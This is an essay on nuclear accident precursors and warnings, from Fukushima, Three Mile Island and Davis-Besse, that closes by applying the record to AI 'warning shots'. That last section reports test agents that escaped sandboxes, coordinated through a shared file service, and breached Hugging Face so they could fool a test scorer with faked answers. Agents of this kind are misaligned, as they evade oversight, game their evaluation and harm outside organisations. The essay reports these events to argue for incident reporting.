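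TEPCO's own Fukushima Daini plant, about 12 kilometres from Daiichi, was another near miss. Wheatley and his colleagues attribute its survival to one remaining external power line and outstanding work by its staff. These plants show that Japanese companies could respond to uncertain evidence under the same regulator, and that fairly small differences in height and power supply could determine the outcome. Because the plants' coastlines and the waves that hit them differed, the comparison does not prove that any particular precaution would have saved Daiichi.

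### Whether the accident was foreseeable

The parliamentary commission concluded that the accident was "manmade" and that its direct causes had all been foreseeable. It emphasised organisations' decisions more than individuals' mistakes. TEPCO had postponed its deadline for a full earthquake safety review from June 2009 to January 2016, without a public decision by the regulator. The delay supports the finding of poor preparation, but it does not show that TEPCO foresaw a particular tsunami.

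The executives said in their defence that the forecasts were uncertain and that they had trusted the people responsible for nuclear safety. "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure," former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro said at his trial, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*. Prosecutors had twice declined to bring charges for lack of evidence, but court-appointed lawyers indicted Takekuro, Muto and former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata in 2016. The lawyers argued that the three had known a tsunami above 10 metres could cause a power failure and a major accident.

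A district court and a high court acquitted all three. Katsumata died in October 2024. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro, finding that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, according to Newsday. The acquittals became final on 11 March (The Japan Times, 2025).

Civil courts disagreed about the same evidence. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen in a shareholder suit. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court found that both the 2002 assessment and the 15.7-metre estimate had considerable scientific reliability. It called Muto's decision to seek more study without taking protective measures "unforgivable". According to Taipei Times (2025), the shareholders had argued that the company could have put an emergency power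 source on higher ground.

The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not a sufficient basis for requiring the company to start construction quickly. The two courts disagreed more about how much evidence should oblige a company to spend money than about what the executives knew.

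Suits against the state also raise the question of whether regulation would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable, largely because a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the larger tsunami that came. In January 2026 it dismissed appeals in nine evacuee lawsuits, leaving in place rulings against TEPCO but not the government, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. 张 (2026) reports in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* that on 2 September the Osaka District Court likewise awarded some of the 221 plaintiffs about 90 million yen in total from TEPCO and nothing from the state. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports another judgment against the company that October, so more payments may follow.

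Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage even if it was not negligent, so TEPCO's payments to evacuees do not settle whether it should have foreseen the accident. The acquittals do not mean that the warnings deserved no response, because a criminal court needs much stronger proof to punish a particular person than an engineer needs to justify waterproofing a door.

The most defensible conclusion is that nobody predicted the 2011 earthquake, but TEPCO had good reason to prepare for a tsunami above 10 metres. The Supreme Court's point about the wall is a serious objection to the claim that the planned construction would certainly have worked, but a weaker one to protecting the plant in several ways, so that its survival did not depend on predicting the exact height and direction of the waves.

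### How the choice depends on the probability

A rough calculation shows why the two sides could look at the same forecast and recommend different things. Assume that:

- an accident costs $100 billion, the average that Wheatley and his colleagues use for one core damage accident;
- a sea wall costs $500 million, in line with the rough estimate inside TEPCO;
- the plant will run for another 20 years;
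- any tsunami above the level of the site causes one such accident without the wall and none with it.

If p is the yearly probability of such a tsunami, and future costs count as much as present ones, the wall avoids an expected loss of

p × 20 × $100 billion

It pays for itself if this exceeds $500 million, so the break-even probability is

0.5 / (20 × 100) = 0.00025

or 1 in 4,000 a year.

| Assumption | Yearly probability | Expected loss avoided | Build the wall? |
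|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's rough estimate | 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | No |
| 10% weight on the government's assessment, 90% on TEPCO's | About 1 in 3,400 | $580 million | Yes, narrowly |
| The government's assessment | 1 in 500 | $4 billion | Yes |

The last row spreads the 6% chance evenly over 30 years. TEPCO's figure was for exceeding the design height, not for reaching the main buildings, so using it here probably overstates the case for the wall. But even someone 90% sure that TEPCO's estimate was right and the government's was wrong would narrowly favour building. Giving the 2002 assessment some weight would have been enough to justify the wall.

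The same method applies to Muto's decision to seek more study. The expected loss from three years without protection is $30 million using TEPCO's probability and $600 million using the government's. A study could be worth $30 million if it might save the company from building a useless $500 million wall. Using the government's probability, however, waiting costs more than the wall. If construction took four years, even a wall ordered in July 2008 would have been unfinished in March 2011.

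Cheaper measures could have been ready sooner. If TEPCO had spent $50 million on watertight doors and a generator with its own switchboards on higher ground, and these had only halved the chance of such an accident, they would still have avoided an expected loss of $100 million at TEPCO's own probability, twice their cost. The generator would have needed its own switchboards on higher ground because it would be useless if the flood destroyed the equipment that distributes its power. At Unit 6, an air-cooled diesel generator survived and still had a working connection, and Units 5 and 6 shut down without core damage.

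## Why warnings were tolerated

TEPCO had an estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami for nearly three years before Fukushima Daiichi flooded, and Babcock & Wilcox had Bert Dunn's memos for thirteen months before Three Mile Island. In both companies somebody competent had understood the danger, but work went on as before. Sociologists and official inquiries have offered several explanations. These call for different remedies, so it is a mistake to use them interchangeably, as people often do.

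### Seven explanations and what would count against them

The oldest explanation comes from the British sociologist Barry Turner, whose paper *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) compared the public inquiries into three major disasters. He found rigid institutional beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders, and "decoy" problems that distracted people from the real one. The leaking relief valve that hid a smaller leak at Davis-Besse closely fits this last description. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner described an incubation period, often lasting years, in which events that contradict accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed. The theory's testable claim is that these events go unnoticed, which is false if the people responsible recognised the danger.

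The sociologist Charles Perrow opened *Normal Accidents* (1984) with Three Mile Island. Stephen Turner's *Normal Accidents of Expertise* (2010) summarises Perrow's idea that failures in complex, tightly coupled systems can interact in ways nobody could anticipate or easily understand. Tight coupling means each step follows the last too quickly for people to intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought they were built into the system, however careful its operators were. Evidence against this explanation would be a slow failure, a single cause that disabled several parts, or a sequence that somebody had already described.

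Diane Vaughan coined "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals that the design did not allow for. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and cleared the next flight, and over time came to regard such damage as normal. The explanation therefore applies only where somebody examined a departure from the norm and accepted it, more than once.

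The President's Commission on Three Mile Island thought that years of operation without harm to the public had turned a belief that the plants were safe into a conviction. Refuting this would require evidence that people ran a plant they thought was unsafe.

Production pressure means that people put off a check or repair because it would take money or time. It doesn't explain why they neglected a step that would have taken almost none of either, and it is at best an incomplete explanation if another company under the same pressure took the step.

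When responsibility is divided, several people each hold part of a warning, or part of the authority to act on it, and can leave the rest to someone else. Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster* contrasts industries where a central body analyses precursors, as in the NRC's programme, with those where each site or company does its own analysis. But a central body can analyse an event without settling who must act on it. Divided responsibility does not explain why a warning was tolerated if one person had both the facts and the authority to act.

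The last explanation comes from GAO, which thought the NRC had set itself a burden of proof over Davis-Besse that it could have met only by shutting the plant down. This explanation fails if the NRC never considered ordering a shutdown, or knew it already had enough evidence to order one.

### The explanations against five cases

A dash means that there is no clear evidence either way, or that the explanation has no bearing on the case.

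| Explanation | Browns Ferry, 1975 | Memos before Three Mile Island | Salem, 1983 | Davis-Besse, 2002 | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incubation | Partly. Some managers thought the foam would not burn, but the electricians knew better. | Fails. Dunn recognised the danger and wrote it down. | Fits. The staff believed that the automatic scram had worked. | Fits. Hardly anyone expected the acid to be wet and corrosive. | Fails. TEPCO and its regulator knew by 2006 what such a flood could do. |
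| Normal accident | Partly. Burning cables started pumps unexpectedly, but the cause was a candle held to foam. | Fails. Two plants had already had a stuck valve and a misleading water level. | Fails. The same neglect disabled two identical breakers. | Fails. Acid ate through one part over several years. | Fails. One flood disabled equipment that stood too low. |
| Normalisation of deviance | Partly. Work continued after small fires, though four supervisors wanted the candles gone. | Fails. Nobody ruled that the risk was acceptable. | Fails. The staff had noticed no failed scram that they could accept. | Fits. Cleaning acid off the air coolers became routine. | Fails. TEPCO sent the 2008 estimate away for study. |
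| Belief in adequate safety | Fits. TVA relied on a laboratory test that understated how foam burns. | Fits. An NRC inspector thought it unreasonable to expect a repeat elsewhere. | Fits. One working breaker in January made the other's failure look minor. | Fits. The NRC's regional office concentrated on plants with worse reputations. | Fits. Official guidance said that plants need not prepare for a long blackout. |
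| Production pressure | – | Fails. A letter to customers would have cost almost nothing. | Unclear. The plant restarted within a day, but the staff saw no reason to wait. | Fits. Staff left acid on the head because of the restart schedule. | Fits. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen. |
| Divided responsibility | Fits. The superintendent knew that the foam burned but not that workers tested it with candles. | Fits. Kelly left the matter to Dunn, and both thought the guidance had gone out. | Fits. Westinghouse's advice on lubrication had not reached its own representative. | Fits. Inspectors saw the clogged filters, and other NRC staff knew about acid corrosion. | Fits. The regulator knew of American emergency measures and did not tell TEPCO. |
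| Burden of proof | – | – | – | Partly. The staff could not show that a nozzle was likely to fail, but the NRC could have ordered a shutdown anyway. | Partly. A government panel wanted persuasive evidence before it created a duty to prepare. |

Normalisation of deviance is probably the most popular of these explanations, but it fits only one case well. The mismatch matters most for the Babcock & Wilcox memos. The engineers Vaughan studied held reviews and reached decisions, whereas Babcock & Wilcox never reached a decision on the memos. A deadline for answering them might have helped, but a stricter standard for accepting risks would not have, because nobody was accepting one.

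Perrow could reply that an engineer with months to think may foresee an interaction that operators in a control room cannot follow. That fairly describes the crew at Three Mile Island and explains their confusion, but it does not explain why the company had left a correct instruction in its files.

The belief that plants were adequately safe fits every case, but people also held it at plants where nothing went wrong, so we cannot use it to predict which warnings they would ignore. Production pressure is a similarly weak explanation in Japan, where the owners of Onagawa and Tokai Daini also had budgets and still built higher or raised a wall. Divided responsibility also fits every case, but it suggests a specific change, such as naming one person who is accountable.

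### The sceptic's reply

All five cases ended in an accident or came close to one, and everyone who later studied them knew it, so hindsight may have picked out the few warnings that came true. Investigators read Dunn's memos because Three Mile Island happened. Nobody has counted the memos in the same company's files about dangers that never occurred, and it is not obvious how a busy manager in February 1978 could have told those memos from Dunn's.

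Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. Readers who were told an ending rated it as more likely than readers who were told none. The effect persisted when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the result.

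Almost any fault looks ominous if analysts imagine a bad enough outcome. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, points out that a burned-out office light bulb would count as a precursor if analysts assumed that the reactor vessel also ruptured.

The precursor programme can help quantify this objection because it also reviewed the reports that came to nothing. Lochbaum counts 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005 and says only 262 of them scored above one in a million. The total is plausible. About 19,400 of the reports date from before 1980, which leaves an average of roughly 1,700 a year from then on. That average is within the range of his annual totals, which fall from 3,861 in 1981 to 372 in 2001.

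The 262 cannot be right, since Sattison's tables contain 324 such precursors for 1984 to 1997 alone. Lochbaum also gives figures for five higher thresholds, and he seems to have mistaken separate bands of scores for running totals. Added together, the bands give

262 + 237 + 166 + 26 + 5 + 3 = 699

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, a status sheet from 2008, puts the total at more than 730. That fits, because Reyes (2006), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, reports 17 precursors for fiscal year 2004 and 15 for 2005, and two more years at that rate would bring 699 to about 731. The bands are less reliable at the top. They include 34 events at 1 in 1,000 or higher, while the NRC's current list of significant precursors has 57. Using the longer list:

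63,005 / 699 ≈ 90 reports for each precursor

63,005 / 57 ≈ 1,100 reports for each significant precursor

A manager in these years who dismissed every report unread as insignificant would have been right 99.9% of the time, which is a serious point in the sceptic's favour.

### What stricter screening misses

Analysts do not have to study every report in depth. In 2024 the NRC's first sort left them 24 reports to study, and eight of those, or one in three, described precursors. In 2019, according to the NRC, they studied 35 and found two precursors.

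A stricter first sort would improve the ratio but miss some real precursors. Suppose 9,000 reports include 100 precursors, the historical rate. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| | Loose screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of precursors passed on | 95% | 70% |
| Share of other reports passed on | 10% | 1% |
| Reports to analyse | 95 + 890 = 985 | 70 + 89 = 159 |
| Reports analysed per precursor found | 10.4 | 2.3 |
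| Precursors missed | 5 | 30 |

The strict screen requires 826 fewer analyses but misses 25 more precursors. At the historical proportion, about two of those 25 would be significant, though the number is probably lower because the worst events are likely easier to spot.

Reyes reports that the programme widened its scope in fiscal year 2000. Between 2001 and 2003 it counted 11 precursors involving cracked housings of control rod drives, which it would previously have set aside as impractical to analyse. The same kind of cracking led to the hole at Davis-Besse.

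Narrower reporting rules have a similar effect that is harder to detect. Lochbaum found that 17 of 458 candidates in fiscal year 2013 were precursors, or 3.7%, and attributed the improvement over earlier decades mainly to plants no longer having to report minor events. With the corrected count, the earlier rate was 1.1%, so the yield roughly tripled. Reviewers read fewer reports for each precursor they find, but they cannot find precursors among events that plants did not report.

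Whether the extra analyses are worth doing depends on their cost. Reyes reports that the programme had $600,000 and 5.3 full-time staff in fiscal year 2007, and about 50 potential precursors from the previous year to analyse. Assuming each member of staff cost $200,000, one analysis cost about $33,000. The strict screen would then save about $27 million, or $1.1 million for each additional precursor missed. By the NRC's figures for Maine Yankee, an idle plant loses $1.1 million in about four days.

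Shutting plants is a different matter. A week's shutdown after every report, at $280,000 a day, would have cost

63,005 × 7 × $280,000 ≈ $123 billion

which is more than the $100 billion that Wheatley and his colleagues use for an average core damage accident. The sceptic is therefore right that nobody could have answered every warning with a shutdown. The objection has much less force against a phone call.

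### Cheap checks that nobody made

A fair test must also avoid hindsight. People must have been able to do the check with what they had at the time, without shutting down a running plant. The check must have been practical to do routinely, since nobody could know which warning would matter.

The warning at Salem would have been easy to check. Reviewers already had the printout that showed the 3.6-second delay. If 70 reactors each tripped ten times a year and someone spent ten minutes checking the times after each trip, the checks would take about 120 hours a year nationwide.

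The memos pass this test too, because Kelly or Dunn could have phoned Nuclear Service at any point in thirteen months to ask whether the new instruction had gone out. Following up one's own memo is ordinary office practice and doesn't require believing that an accident is coming.

The superintendent at Browns Ferry already knew that the foam burned. After the small fire two days before the major one, a supervisor could easily have stopped the use of candles until the crew had a safer way to find leaks.

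Millstone also belongs on the list, although nothing went wrong there. Calculating the heat load before the early unloadings would have taken little effort, and the result would probably have been reassuring, as it is for most such checks.

For Davis-Besse, the answer depends on the date. In April 2000 the plant was already shut for refuelling, and cleaning the head completely would probably have exposed the damage but lengthened the outage. By November 2001 an inspection would have required a shutdown, so it fails the test, but NRC staff could have asked to see the company's photographs of the head.

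Fukushima Daiichi fails the test because TEPCO had already made the cheap check when it commissioned the 2008 estimate. TEPCO then had to decide whether to spend a lot of money based on a disputed forecast, and the warning about hindsight deserves the most weight here. TEPCO's cracked core shrouds also fail the test, because the inspectors had already found the cracks.

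## What precursor programmes achieved

Serious precursors have become far rarer in the United States since the 1970s. It is harder to show that the NRC's programme or any other caused the decline, and harder still to show that the remaining risk is low.

### How much rarer serious events became

The NRC lists 57 significant precursors, meaning those scored at 1 in 1,000 or higher. The table groups them by period, omitting one from 1969. The NRC gives no reactor-years for the list, so the rates are based on approximate numbers of reactors.

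| Period | Significant precursors | Reactors running, on average | Reactor-years per event | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 40 | 45 | 11 | 1.0 |
| 1980–89 | 12 | 90 | 75 | 0.04 |
| 1990–99 | 3 | 108 | 360 | 0.01 |
| 2000–24 | 1 | 100 | 2,500 | 0.006 |

There were apparently no more in fiscal year 2025, though the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) used criteria that the agency had revised that August.

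Part of the fall could come from the cruder scoring method used until 1992. If that method exaggerated every score tenfold, thirteen events from the 1970s would still qualify, or one per 35 reactor-years, but only one from the 1980s and two from the 1990s would. The rate would still have fallen about seventyfold since the 1970s, but nearly all of the clear improvement would have come by the early 1980s.

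The apparent fall after 2000 is less certain. If the true rate had stayed constant from 1990, at least three of the last four events would have fallen in the 1990s by chance about one time in twelve. A fifth event, a loss of outside power at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in 2020, fell just short of the threshold with a score of 0.0008, according to Thaggard (2021) in *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report*.

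Scrams are a useful check because counting them needs no risk model. In 1983 NRC staff assumed that a reactor needed its scram system about ten times a year. An unplanned scram normally requires an event report, and in 2024 licensees filed 165 event reports of all kinds, fewer than two per reactor. The scram rate must therefore have fallen by more than four-fifths. Fewer scrams mean less risk even if the backup systems are no better, because those systems have fewer chances to fail.

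The NRC counted 74 ordinary precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, but found no overall trend within the decade. Thaggard had reported a statistically significant fall for 2011 to 2020, which shares six years with the later period. With only about seven precursors a year, trends are hard to detect. The rate would have to nearly triple over a decade for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

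### What caused the fall

In 2021 Thaggard cited the falling number of precursors as evidence that NRC oversight remained effective. In 2025 the NRC drew the same conclusion from a flat trend. Both trends suggest that safety had not deteriorated, but neither shows why.

The precursor programme cannot have caused the first big drop in events, because it did not publish its first report until 1982. The list has 21 events from 1977 to 1979, an average of seven a year, but only three in 1980 and three in 1981, when about as many reactors were running. The response to Three Mile Island is a more likely cause.

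An event at Crystal River in Florida in February 1980 supports this explanation. The reactor, another Babcock & Wilcox design, lost power to some of its instruments, and the PORV opened and stuck. With about 70% of those instruments dead or inaccurate, the operator decided there was too little information to justify stopping high-pressure injection. The coolant system filled completely and about 43,000 gallons (160 cubic metres) of water spilled into the containment, but the core was undamaged. Babcock & Wilcox's service department had worried about this kind of overfilling in 1977.

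Auxiliary feedwater systems also seem to have improved. Between 1973 and 1978, seven reactors had significant precursors in which the auxiliary pumps failed or could not deliver enough water. The only later entries describing such a failure are from Davis-Besse, in 1981 and 1985.

Other changes are harder to credit to a particular rule. Sixteen entries involve a loss of outside power, but none of those occurred between 1982 and 1987, and only one came after the station blackout rule of 1988. The drop began before the rule, so the rule cannot have caused it. The rule may still have made later power losses less dangerous by giving some plants another generator.

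Investigators and regulators made changes in response to the events at Browns Ferry and Salem without waiting for a precursor score. The scoring programme's contribution is less visible. Its analysts use real events to correct the NRC's risk models, for example on common-cause failures and repairs by operators, and send the finished analyses to licensees.

Several rival explanations probably account for some of the improvement:

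- **Retirement of weak plants.** This explains little of the fall in the number of events. Of the 40 significant precursors in the 1970s, 33 happened at reactors that their owners did not retire until after 2000.
- **Reporting rules.** Plants file far fewer reports than they did in 1981, which could hide small precursors. A significant one usually involves a scram or the loss of a whole safety function, and plants still have to report those.
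- **Risk models.** Plant-specific models can lower a score without any change at the plant. They can also make a plant safer by showing its owner which repairs matter most.
- **Better maintenance.** This probably did much of the work, but it doesn't compete with the other explanations, because event reports, inspections or a new owner could all have led to it.

From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, which bore the cost themselves when a reactor stood idle. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested the effect of this change in ownership using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the sold reactors with the change at the rest. For example, if scrams fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a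 reduction of 0.2 scrams a year.

Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors of method and data in this line of research, and found much smaller and less significant effects on unplanned shutdowns. In an article for general readers, *Despite previous worries* (2014), Hausman claims only that safety did not get worse and may have improved, which seems a fair reading of both studies.

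The sales may have reduced precursors indirectly. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, a research summary, associates deregulation and consolidation with a 10-percentage-point rise in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors spent fewer days shut down. Owners who want fewer shutdowns have a reason to replace failing parts even without precursor reports. But the sales came too late to explain the main decline, since all but one of the significant precursors happened before 2000.

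No comparable study seems to have isolated the effect of INPO, peer review or the precursor programme. Isolating any one effect would be difficult because all three reached every American plant at about the same time, leaving no reactors without them for comparison.

### Seven events at Davis-Besse

Repeated events at the same plant also help show whether people learn from precursors, because nobody there can plausibly claim not to have heard of the earlier event. Davis-Besse has seven entries on the list, and no other reactor has more than three. At the average rates for the period, the expected number for a reactor that started in 1977 is about 0.5. If events were distributed randomly among reactors, the chance of such a reactor having seven or more would be less than one in a million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, even allowing for the fact that Davis-Besse is the worst of about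 a hundred reactors.

The highest-scoring event on the list since the 1970s happened at Davis-Besse on 9 June 1985, six years after Three Mile Island. Lochbaum's *Davis-Besse* (2005), which draws on the NRC's investigation, describes the sequence. At 1:35 a.m., with the reactor at 90% power, one of the two main feedwater pumps tripped. The reactor scrammed about 30 seconds later. A false signal then closed the main steam valves, cutting off the steam that drove the other main feedwater pump.

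An operator tried to start auxiliary feedwater by hand, but pressed the buttons for low steam pressure instead of low water level. This shut the valves between the auxiliary pumps and the steam generators. Both pumps then ran too fast and tripped, so they would have failed even with the valves open. The steam generators boiled dry and the coolant heated up, which opened the PORV three times. According to the NRC's *Issue 125*, the valve was slow to close the third time, so the pressure dropped rapidly.

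Operators ran through the plant to open valves by hand and refit the fuses of a spare pump. They restored feedwater before the core began to uncover, which the NRC estimated could have happened after 37 minutes. The event scored 0.01.

The plant had known about most of these weaknesses:

- Both main feedwater pumps had malfunctioned a week earlier. Managers restarted the plant with extra instruments to monitor them.
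- A pressure instrument installed in 1984 had already caused two false signals like the one that closed the steam valves.
- Six months before the event, managers had told the NRC that the manual controls could shut off auxiliary feedwater by mistake.
- The plant had removed the spare pump's fuses, with the NRC's permission, because a burst pipe there could have disabled an auxiliary pump.
- A display system added after Three Mile Island to help operators follow an accident was broken.

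Lochbaum is a critic of the industry, but NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-50* (1985) confirms that the crew was running one main feedwater pump in manual because of earlier trouble in automatic. The plant had also had an earlier event that more closely resembled the later one. In January 1985, according to NRC's *Precursor Description and Analysis*, the reactor tripped during a test, lost main feedwater and then lost one of its auxiliary pumps.

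The auxiliary pumps had been a problem for even longer. One failed to reach full speed on the night the PORV stuck open in September 1977. Tests that December found faults in the speed controls of both pumps, and in 1981 a badly adjusted speed control stopped one from starting. The programme did not score any of these problems highly enough, or early enough, to lead to a repair before 1985.

The NRC sent its investigation report to every licensee within two months. NRC's *Issue 122* also records a wider concern that a common fault in the discharge valves could disable all of a plant's auxiliary feedwater. Davis-Besse has had no further significant precursor involving its feedwater pumps, so it apparently fixed them. Its next significant precursor was the corroded reactor head in 2002, after staff had again spent years working around a known fault.

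Similar faults still occur elsewhere. In June 2026 the NRC issued a White finding to the V.C. Summer plant over the speed control of a steam-driven emergency feedwater pump. The American Nuclear Society reports that the plant had done no maintenance on the pump's governor valve linkage since 2017. The problem was much less serious than the one at Davis-Besse in 1985, which scored at least a thousand times higher than a White finding. The industry had reduced the consequences of such a fault but had not eliminated the neglect of maintenance.

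### How low the remaining risk is

A few rare events make up most of the total score. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for 66% of the sum for all 57 significant precursors. Two losses of outside power account for about the same share of the total for 2015 to 2024. It would take 160 ordinary precursors, each scored at 5 in a million, to match Duane Arnold's score. A year with ten small precursors can therefore be safer than a year with one large one, so counting precursors is a poor way to measure risk.

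The scores for the 1970s add up to about one expected accident, and one happened, at Three Mile Island. This match supports the scores only weakly, because without Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco the sum would be only 0.3, and a single accident would not have been very surprising then either.

For 2000 to 2024, the sum of 0.006 implies a rate of about 1 in 400,000 per reactor-year. That is too low to use as an accident rate because it omits all the lesser precursors. A single fire like the one at Browns Ferry would also have raised it almost seventyfold. A site with few past precursors can still have several in a short time. South Texas had only one before 2024, then three that year.

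The absence of accidents is even weaker evidence. American reactors ran for about 4,500 reactor-years from 1980 to 2024 without core damage. By the formula used earlier for scrams, this rules out only rates above about 1 per 1,500 reactor-years, or one accident every 16 years across 95 reactors. Showing that the rate is below the guideline for older plants, 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which is more than three centuries for 95 reactors.

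For now, diesel generators deserve the most attention. They accounted for 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024. That equals the three-year record set from 1990 to 1992, when about a sixth more reactors were running. The rise is not yet statistically significant, but a plant needs its diesels during a loss of outside power, the type of event that produced the decade's two highest scores. If the chance that a diesel fails rises from 5% to 7%, the chance that two independent diesels both fail nearly doubles, from 0.25% to 0.49%.

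## What the nuclear record implies for AI warning shots

An AI warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger of something much worse. It resembles a nuclear precursor but is harder to identify, because an NRC analyst can list the further failures that would have led to core damage, and nobody can yet do that for a disaster caused by AI.

The debate about warning shots was mostly hypothetical until July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. An agent is software that uses an AI model and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

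### Whether a warning shot would lead to action

The hopeful argument is that the danger from AI is too abstract for most politicians now, but a frightening incident could move them to act. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two treaties, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that have them. American companies founded INPO within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident.

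Pessimists draw on the same history. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, and Fukushima, which has the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international event scale, produced only a non-binding action plan. Chernobyl did lead to treaties, but it had spread fallout across Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts, the lawyers and the Soviet Union as a member. Similarly, countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, but diplomats had been preparing for years and industry was developing substitutes. A warning shot supplies only a recognised problem, and the political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policy changes when such a problem coincides with a workable solution and favourable politics.

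Pessimists also fear that people will get used to a series of small incidents, or that a scare will increase demand for AI as a defence. The second fear has some support. Six days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cybersecurity. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many of these companies had just urged the US government not to ban AI models that anyone can download.

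These historical cases are too few, and too famous to be a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate odds. They do suggest that the response to a warning depends heavily on what people have prepared beforehand.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running its agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have kept many of them off the internet and apart from one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for others in a shared file service, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An internal team noticed such behaviour in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

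In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the file service. Staff rebuilt it, closed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly a day later. The agents had opened five customer datasets at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. The harm was limited, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more.

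OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 had joined the attack. The agents had worked out within hours how to fake the answers to their test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting the fakes. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were guarding against.

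Some observers doubted how much the breach revealed. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought that talk of AI "going rogue" shifted blame from the company to its product. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, noted that the test ran without the safeguards used in public products, but still thought it should be a wake-up call. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This supports Marcus's caveat, but it also means OpenAI had effective protection and left it off while testing how well its models could hack.

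### Other incidents and the developers' responses

Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar case.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). OpenAI acknowledged the Australian intrusion only after the Hugging Face breach had become public. California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged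 cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work after their incidents. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release and delayed its largest planned run. It also paused most other work with its most capable models after an agent in training got past internet restrictions on 20 September (Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). By 28 September, it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed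 within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The pauses were expensive, which is evidence against the view that warnings change nothing. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume.

### Following the breach through the nuclear steps

The table compares what American nuclear plants must do after an event with the arrangements for leading AI developers in late 2026.

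| Step | Nuclear plants | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Required | Mostly left to the developer |
| Report to a regulator | Required, even if nobody was harmed | Required in California and the EU, mainly after serious harm; New York follows in January 2027 |
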